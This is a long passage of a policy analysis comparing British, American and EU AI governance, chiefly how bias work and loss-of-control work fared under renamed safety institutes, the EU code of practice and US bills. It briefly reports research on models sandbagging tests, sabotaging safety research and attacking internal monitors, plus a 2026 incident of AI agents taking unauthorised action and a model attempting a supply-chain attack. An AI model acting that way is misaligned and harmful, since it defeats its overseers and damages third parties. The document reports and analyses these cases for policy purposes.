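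| Cyberattack and defence | at least 8 | Tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 (all 2026) |
| Biology | 2 | Whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools; removing dangerous data from the training of protein models (both October 2026) |
| Loss of control | at least 12 | Self-replication (spring 2025); models that hide their abilities in tests (December 2025); sabotage of safety research (April 2026); attacks on companies' internal monitors (July 2026) |

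The number of posts is a poor measure of effort. AISI keeps much of its work on dangerous science secret, so two posts on biology say little about how much it does. And the few studies of users were very large. For the persuasion study, which came out in *Science*, AISI and its university partners ran three experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

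AISI has also studied emotional reliance. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, by AISI researcher Gausen, describes research in which people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less. Models that sought a relationship moderately, rather than strongly, produced the most attachment. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may select for features that people like at first but that harm them later, which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. AISI also supported ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of how chatbots and AI companions might radicalise their users. In June 2026 AISI was still hiring for a "Societal Impacts" team. The advertisement, *Research Engineer*, lists the risks as crime, loss of trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving something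 away.

One of AISI's experiments on users is also existential-risk work. It is a game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player has instructions either to be honest or to lie, so the detective must ask questions that expose a lie. AISI built a chatbot that can play either role, and compares its results with human players' over repeated rounds. The results can show which groups of people a chatbot deceives most easily, and how it might get personal information out of them. AISI also wants to use the results in its work on loss of control, because a model that escaped oversight would probably have to deceive the people in charge of it.

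AISI does not appear to publish its staff numbers or budget by team, but its grants give some idea of its priorities. In April 2025 it announced 20 awards from the call for research on AI's wider effects, worth up to £200,000 each and at most £4 million in total. By February 2026 its fund for alignment research had reached £27 million, and the first 60 projects had been chosen. Other organisations contributed to that fund, so the gap overstates the British government's own preference for alignment research. Still, a minister said in June 2026 that the government was supporting alignment "in particular", according to a transcript on Westminster Brief.

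### Whether a security institute should test for bias

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from AISI's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that ignoring such problems could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear who would deal with bias if AISI did not.

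Others disliked the new focus for different reasons. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the prospect that AISI would examine military uses of AI, but feared that superficial checks would make those systems look safe before they were. She questioned whether AISI could do security work well while depending on partnerships with the companies it tests. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the Center for Data Innovation complained that AISI still worried too much about risk, when it could have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people adopt the technology.

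The government's defence is that other bodies are better placed to deal with discrimination. As a technology minister, Clark told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. An equality or employment regulator knows the law on hiring and can look at what an employer did with the software. The founding paper gives another reason to specialise, which is that some national-security tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them. Gao and colleagues could audit fourteen models for racial bias from outside government, but hardly anyone else there can safely check whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work. If AISI has a limited number of experts, it makes sense to use them on tests that nobody else can run.

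This is a good argument for making bias a small part of AISI's work, but a weaker one for excluding it. A regulator usually sees one employer's product at a time, after the developer has finished the underlying model. AISI often gets the model before release, when the developer could still fix a fault that would otherwise reach thousands of employers. A test with pairs of names also needs few resources compared with a simulated cyberattack. It would not replace an audit of the finished product, but a regulator could use the results to decide where to look.

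The defence also depends on the other bodies doing their part. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports research and is not a regulator. The founding paper had named the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, among the organisations whose work on societal impacts AISI would build on. In July 2025 Kyle proposed that the institute, too, shift its focus to defence and national security, according to Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*. A year later the new government of Andy Burnham disbanded Kyle's department. AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* lists where several other units went but does not mention a new location for the work on bias, which makes Birtwistle's question harder to answer now than when he asked it.

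AISI's narrower remit has not given it any power over companies either. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on their goodwill to see new models. In a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The minister had just said that other rules already apply to AI in use, and that the government had taken powers to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about giving AISI binding powers, the answer began by restating its research remit (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

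### The American institute

The US AI Safety Institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. It worked closely with its British counterpart, and in late 2024 the two jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

The Trump administration changed the institute's language before renaming it. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had rewritten the research agreement for the institute's outside partners. The new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills sought from partners, so both the existential-risk side and the accountability side lost their usual terms. NIST also asked partners to give priority to reducing "ideological bias".

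On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's work includes testing for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and looking for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The word "demonstrable" could exclude much existential-risk work, since nobody can demonstrate a full loss of control before it happens. CAISI could still learn something about loss of control from cyber tests of what a model does on its own.

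CAISI also has to be the industry's main contact in government and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These duties are hard to combine with testing, because a centre that lobbies against foreign rules has a reason to play down findings that support them.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation because the core mission would continue. Carvao (2025) wrote in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the government had turned away from both "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" in favour of speed and competition. Both have a point. Testing did continue, and in July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But it covered cyber capability, which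 is useful to a government that wants to know how far behind its rivals are. Some members of Congress want to establish the centre in law, which would make its remit harder to change.

### Who gained from the narrowing

Existential-risk work in Britain has done well since the renaming. It has a large grant fund and a place in AISI close to the prime minister, and its subject has become much less hypothetical. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on). The security test had produced evidence about loss of control, so a minister who cares only about security now has a reason to fund work on loss of control too.

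Existential-risk work probably gained little from the removal of bias from AISI's remit. AISI had published almost nothing on discrimination, so it can't have had many staff or much money to move from that work. Alignment funding more likely grew because models became more capable. Accountability work lost mainly the promise of future research on bias, which was valuable because AISI can examine models that outside auditors can't. Research on manipulation and emotional reliance survived because officials could describe it as protecting people from a dangerous capability, and they never described research on discrimination that way.

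The American case suggests that a security remit doesn't reliably protect existential-risk work. Lutnick used much the same language as Kyle but left out loss of control. Changing political priorities explain both renamings better than competition between the two kinds of work does. Both kinds were dropped from the American remit, while Kyle chose to keep existential-risk work in the British one. He dropped bias with a press release, and a later minister could drop loss of control as easily.

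## The European Union's AI Act and its code for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act is a statute that only its legislators can change, so the EU cannot change its priorities as easily as British ministers did. The Act came into force in August 2024 and covers both discrimination and loss of control. It places one set of duties on people who sell or use AI for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, and another on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026 legislators delayed the first set and left the second unchanged.

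### Two sets of duties

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to how people use it. The Act bans a few uses outright, including some forms of social scoring and crime prediction. It classes others as high-risk, including uses in employment, education, credit assessment, policing and critical infrastructure. Companies may sell AI for these purposes, but they have to manage the risks and check their data for bias. These rules are mostly accountability work, since the people they protect are rejected applicants, borrowers and suspects.

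The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament added them, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) attributes the late addition to the sudden spread of generative AI among the public. The open letter asking for the Act to cover general-purpose AI had support both from people worried about extinction and from people working on accountability for present-day AI.

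The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread to the many products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Regulators presume a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

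Fundamental rights and public safety therefore appear in the same definition. A single clause could require a developer to deal with both a model that discriminates and one that escapes control, so one law would serve both aims in the strictest sense. But the definition uses the words "specific to", and a developer could argue that discrimination is not specific to the most advanced models because weaker ones discriminate too.

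### Four versions of a list

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the late addition of general-purpose AI to the Act left the rules rather vague. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign and use to show that they comply. Europe's standards bodies would normally work out such details, but *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that they were too slow for duties that had to apply within a year.

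The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, first planned to write the code in private. After public and political pressure, it opened the process and appointed independent experts as chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter and would lead the group on technical safeguards. About 1,000 people attended the first meeting in September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, and only 4% represented model developers. But the developers also had their own workshop with the AI Office, where CSIS expected the most important discussions to happen.

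The chairs published three drafts before the final code. The table shows where each version put the main risks. Companies had to assess everything on the main list.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
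| Cyberattack | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional | Companies must consider it, but may then set it aside |

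DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists discrimination among the six types of risk in the code's first draft. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs narrowed this risk to "large-scale, illegal discrimination" and excluded deliberate misuse. For example, they wrote, one model used to build many products could carry "illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". Privacy and sexual images made without consent were on a secondary list of risks that companies had to consider.

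The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to democracy. The chairs said they wanted the main list to contain only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and thought that some of the others, though serious, were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

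### What the critics of the drafts wanted

Some companies had the opposite complaint to the one rights groups would make. In *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the first draft, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected that the list favoured "remote and speculative risks" chosen by a few large developers. It called loss of control speculative and not clearly defined. It wanted more attention to the harm that immature products could do at scale, such as outages caused by faulty AI-written code or errors in deciding who gets unemployment benefit. The objection looked more reasonable in 2024 than it does after the unauthorised attacks by AI agents that AISI examined in 2026.

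Hugging Face also had a commercial interest, because large developers already had safety teams working on these risks, while smaller ones would have had to start from nothing. It thought there was better evidence for discrimination than for loss of control, but it didn't simply want one to replace the other. It doubted that anyone could measure discrimination in a model without knowing how people would use the model. The chairs' decision to leave discrimination to the rules on finished products is easier to defend if Hugging Face was right about measurement.

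The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe, a digital-rights group, disagreed. Its *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that a widely used model can multiply an old harm by reaching more people. It also cited research on prejudice against African-American English. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against it, so in this case the harm grew with the capability. The evidence on discrimination in general is more mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the gap against Black-named applicants had disappeared or reversed in newer models. But a reversed gap is also discrimination, and a developer won't know which way its model is biased unless somebody tests it.

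CDT also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. The EU's law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's own rules on high-risk uses apply to finished systems, and some products built on a powerful model are not high-risk.

In late March 2025, CDT and more than a dozen other organisations and individuals wrote to the Commission. Their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), asked the Commission to make sure that the main list covered risks to fundamental rights and to children. Most of the organisations do accountability work, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's-rights group 5Rights. But The Future Society and Pour Demain also signed, two think tanks that work largely on governing advanced AI and are closer to the existential-risk side. Pour Demain has also asked for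 the AI Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Loss of control was already on the list, and restoring discrimination would have made the code longer and perhaps harder to get companies to sign. These think tanks would therefore have had a reason to stay quiet if the two aims had been competing for places. The letter's signatories did not ask the chairs to remove anything in exchange. Politicians who had negotiated the Act also supported them, telling the Commission that the Act's definition of systemic risk covered fundamental rights.

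The letter contains the best evidence of why discrimination moved. The chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to deal with human rights and child sexual abuse material. They feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

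Other developers wanted further cuts. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission that puts the industry's case, argues that some provisions are too complex or go beyond the Act, and that they would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. Like the distraction argument, this argument appeals to scarce resources, but it supports a shorter list of duties. A large developer could afford to test for both racial bias and loss of control.

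Loss of control therefore seems to have stayed on the list partly because the leading companies had already agreed to test for it. Existential-risk researchers had spent years persuading them to, which gave the existential-risk side an advantage when the chairs needed the companies' signatures. Critics can fairly call this industry influence over which risks were listed. But it differs from existential-risk campaigners pushing discrimination off the list, and the letter is evidence that some of them tried to keep it on.

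### The compromise in the final code

The chairs kept four risks on the main list in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but they made discrimination harder to ignore than it had been in the third draft. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must now go through these steps:

1. It lists the risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health.
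2. It decides which of them are systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
3. It adds the four main risks, whatever it decided in the second step.
4. It works out how each risk on the resulting list could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
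5. It decides whether each risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

A developer can exclude discrimination at the second step, but not loss of control. It might conclude that its model's bias is no worse than a weaker model's, and therefore not "specific" to advanced capabilities. It would then have no duty under the code to test for that bias or reduce it. However, the chairs listed "discriminatory bias" among the tendencies that can give rise to a systemic risk, so a regulator could challenge a developer that dismissed it too quickly.

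*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise. It notes that the four main risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns, and that fundamental rights barely come up except under manipulation. This describes the main list fairly but understates the duty to consider other risks.

Rights holders had more success. A news publishers' group complained that it was "just not good enough" to ask AI companies for "best efforts" to avoid using protected work without permission (Euronews, 2025). The chairs replaced "best efforts" with firmer commitments in the final version, according to Freshfields' *The Final General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They were evidently still willing to ask more of the companies that late, so their treatment of discrimination was a choice and not just the result of running out of time.

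By early 2026, 24 developers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. *Regulating AI Agents* also reports concerns that leading American developers had privileged access to the late stages of drafting. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still requires Meta to assess systemic risks and satisfy the Commission in some other way.

### What applies in December 2026

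Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since August 2025. For the first year the European Commission could not punish them, and its AI Office instead collected information and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, including the biggest developers.

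The rules for high-risk uses were also due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several EU technology laws. Parliament and the Council adopted the part on AI as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The rules for hiring, credit, education and policing now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, as National Law Review reports. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

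Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The omnibus also kept the existing bans and added one. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission had opened an investigation into X in January over such images from Grok. The new ban is a form of accountability for present-day AI, so the omnibus did not weaken all such accountability. Legislators found it easier to agree on protecting children than on preventing discrimination, as was also the case with the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

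### Why legislators delayed one half

In the omnibus, legislators postponed protections for job applicants and borrowers while the rules on catastrophic risk went ahead. This appears to fit the distraction argument, but the reasons they gave had nothing to do with existential risk. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the Commission wanted to streamline the law, reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) likewise presents the changes as support for companies.

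There was also a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules, which depend on technical standards that tell a company, for example, what counts as a sufficient check for bias. According to CSIS, the standards bodies were meant to finish these by April 2025, and Danish Standards says the delay was partly to let companies have the standards before the rules applied. The rules for general-purpose models avoided this problem because they rely on the Code of Practice, which took less than a year to write. Legislators had chosen that faster route because they doubted that standards could be ready in time, and the standards for the high-risk rules were indeed late.

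The missing standards made some delay convenient, but they probably don't explain the whole decision. Legislators could have kept the deadline and published interim guidance, or put a code in place for high-risk uses as well. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the omnibus with Mario Draghi's report on Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies and that Brussels has delayed them without fixing them. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

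Pressure from industry and slow progress on standards therefore explain the delay better than competition between the two aims. The number of companies affected probably mattered as well. Only a few developers have models with systemic risk, and most had already signed the code, whereas the high-risk rules cover many vendors, employers and banks across Europe whose governments listen to them. Postponing the rules for systemic-risk models would also have saved European firms very little, because most of the leading developers are foreign.

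The two halves could still compete for officials' time, but the Act limits this by having the AI Office supervise general-purpose models and national authorities supervise most other systems. The sixteen-month delay to the high-risk rules does not automatically give the AI Office more staff, but a national government could use it as a reason to put off hiring people who know how to investigate biased software.

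### A general-purpose model that screens job applicants

Suppose a French employer buys screening software from a Dutch vendor, and the vendor has built it on an American developer's general-purpose model. The Act applies to all three, since it covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The model is powerful enough to count as having systemic risk. The duties fall roughly as follows:

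| Who | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Document the model; give vendors information about what it can and cannot do; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Dutch vendor | Manage risks to applicants' rights; check its data for bias; design the product so that people can oversee it | December 2027 |
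| French employer | Follow the vendor's instructions; put a competent person in charge of overseeing the software; tell applicants that it is in use | December 2027 |

If the employer had built its own software on the model, it would have the vendor's duties as well.

Suppose the underlying model marks down applicants who write in a particular dialect. The employer sees only scores and may not notice the pattern. The employer probably has no duty to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before using it, since that requirement, according to CDT, covers public authorities and only some private organisations.

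The vendor is better placed to notice a problem, but its duties may not cover the cause. It has to deal with risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own product or by providing adequate technical information. CDT argues that this excludes a fault in someone else's model, since redesigning the product would not change the model. CDT also thinks the duty to check training data for bias has no effect here unless the same company made both the model and the product.

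CDT's reading seems too pessimistic about what the vendor can do. The vendor could run paired applications through its product, as Gao and colleagues did with names, and switch models if the scores differed. Choosing a model is surely part of designing the product. But switching won't help much if the leading models share the fault, and the vendor may not know what to test for. Under the third draft, developers had to record how they looked for bias in their training data but did not have to show vendors those records.

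The developer could fix the fault for every vendor at once, but its duty to do so is the least certain. It has to consider discrimination when it lists possible risks, but it can conclude that the problem is not specific to advanced models and assess it no further. If the same model tried to disable its monitoring, the developer would have to assess that risk before release, and the Commission could fine the developer for failing to do so.

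Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on older equality and data-protection laws. She can use them against the employer, but without the records that the high-risk rules would have required, she would have to show that the software treated her unfairly. After that date the vendor and employer will have clearer duties, but there may still be no one responsible for bias in the model itself. Under the second draft, the developer would have had to test for such bias before any vendor built on the model. The Commission could restore most of that protection by updating the code, without another vote in Parliament.

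## American AI legislation: joint campaigns and the bargains that test them

The United States has no law comparable to the European Union's statute covering both discrimination and loss of control, so most American rules on AI come from the states. Existential-risk groups and accountability groups have campaigned together, first for bills in California and then against attempts in Congress to override state laws. In 2026 members of Congress began to offer federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for limits on state regulation. The offer strained the alliance because existential-risk groups stood to gain more from it than accountability groups did.

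### Two California bills

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which there means they helped to draft and promote it. They were Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the non-profit behind the extinction statement), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power.

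The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, ten times the number in the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that these models did not help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, in keeping with Economic Security's concern about a few companies controlling the technology.

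Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with venture capitalists and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Mozilla, which often sides with accountability groups, worried about its effect on models that anyone can download and modify.

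Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Accountability campaigners often make the same complaint about existential-risk work. But they gained nothing from the veto, because AB 2930, a separate bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, had failed in the legislature a month earlier.

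Wiener tried again with Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It asks much less of developers:

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Means of shutting the model down | Required | None |
| Reporting a serious safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
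| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

Encode and Economic Security sponsored this bill too, this time with the Secure AI Project, another safety group, instead of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Anthropic endorsed it. The largest developers had already promised to do much of what the bill requires, so it was hard for them to call it unworkable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds that across the states, the strictest bills on frontier models failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Existing company practice also helped keep loss of control among the risks covered by the EU's code.

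Both California bills were existential-risk bills with one sponsor from outside that field, Economic Security. It got a plan for the computing cluster, which survived into SB 53. Neither bill dealt with discrimination, so neither offered anything to a rejected job applicant.

### Pre-emption and the ten-year ban

Congress can displace state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar them from going further. In May 2025 House Republicans put a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, without putting federal laws in their place. States could not have regulated hiring software or the training of a dangerous model, so campaigners on present-day harms and on existential risk both had a reason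 to fight the provision.

On 19 May, 141 organisations sent Congress a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a lobbying group that draws on "safety-focused" and "effective altruism-aligned" donors, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the National Fair Housing Alliance, EPIC, Data & Society and DAIR also signed. DAIR is the institute of Timnit Gebru, who is among the harshest critics of effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety did not sign.

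Most of the letter is about accountability, covering hiring, housing, health care, policing and deepfakes. Catastrophic risk gets part of one sentence, which mentions biological weapons and cyberattacks against infrastructure. The signatories expected to "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but they were united on this provision. The letter is a very clear example of the incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas call for.

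Encode led a second letter on 27 June with Common Sense Media and two other child and youth advocacy groups. More than 100 organisations signed, including the civil-rights group NAACP, the Institute for Family Studies and many groups that oppose human trafficking. They wrote about AI companions, deepfake pornography and addictive feeds, but did not mention racial discrimination or catastrophe. Protecting children brought together people who agree on little else, and it did so again in the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

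On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was less solid than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it only after a compromise with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. State politicians also had their own reasons to object. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption* counts 260 state lawmakers who wrote to Congress against the ban, 130 of them Republicans. The joint campaign helped, but the ban might well have failed without it.

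Public Citizen credited the summer's victory over pre-emption to Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, doctors and child-safety campaigners. It did not mention anyone worried about extinction. Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders dropped the provision in December. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for Congress to follow. It would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers but bar them from regulating AI development, which the administration considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

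Existential-risk groups gave up very little by opposing the ban in 2025, because nobody offered them a federal safety law in return for their support until June 2026.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) sets out the main terms.

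The draft Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan had to cover theft of the model, serious incidents, and the risk that a model used inside the company might evade oversight. Violations could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also have written CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law. People worried about loss of control had been asking for most of these measures for years.

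In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said that the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

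The draft Obernolte-Trahan bill offered accountability groups some money for worker training and AI education, but no federal protection against biased software. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* lists what the draft left out, including algorithmic discrimination, discrimination in housing and employment, fraud, AI companions and deepfakes. States can still act on a problem that a federal bill merely omits, so part of this complaint is about a missed opportunity. The more serious charge is that the draft would also have stopped states from filling some of these gaps.

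More than 100 organisations made that charge in a letter of 18 June, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). They argued that nobody can separate developing a model from deploying it, because a company can prevent dangerous behaviour only by training the model to avoid it. A state that forbids a model to help build a bioweapon, or an algorithm to refuse loans on the basis of race, is in effect telling developers how to train their systems. Companies could therefore challenge nearly any state AI law as a rule about development. The letter gives the example of AB 1064, the California bill on children's chatbots that Newsom vetoed. The bill would have governed which products companies could offer, but critics said it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

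The argument goes too far in one respect, because a law that forbids a bank to discriminate does not "specifically" regulate development. The bank can comply by switching to another model or changing how it uses the one it has. A state would have a good chance of winning that case, but the signatories worried mainly about the cost of the case. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop even a strong claim against one of the world's richest companies.

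The draft would also have created a gap like the one in the EU's rules. If a general-purpose model marked down applicants who wrote in a particular dialect, a state could have acted against the employer, but it probably could not have ordered the developer to correct the model. The federal duties would not have applied either, because biased hiring falls far short of their threshold of 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

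Existential-risk groups could have accepted the deal, and the Institute for Law & AI, which researches the law of advanced AI, came closest to doing so. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said it should not pass as written. The Institute thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it, and its chief executive told Roll Call that states had done far more for child safety and consumers. The Alliance also signed the letter of 18 June, along with the AI Now Institute, Data & Society, unions and Public Citizen.

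Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sign that letter, but ARI, at least, opposed the draft. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called pre-emption a "generational mistake", and ARI paid for advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. In MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, ARI named civil-rights enforcement among the things at stake, along with protection for artists and for children online. House Democrats' own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it came out, writing in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

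### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. On 23 July 2026 they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, to whom developers would report serious incidents. The largest developers would also have to undergo independent audits, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would let the government halt the deployment of a dangerous model.

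The sponsors narrowed the range of state laws that the bill would displace. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a single national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". But they removed the three-year limit, so whatever the bill displaced would stay displaced until Congress changed its mind. Going by the sponsors' descriptions, four kinds of state rule would fare roughly as follows:

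| State rule | Ten-year ban, 2025 | June draft, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
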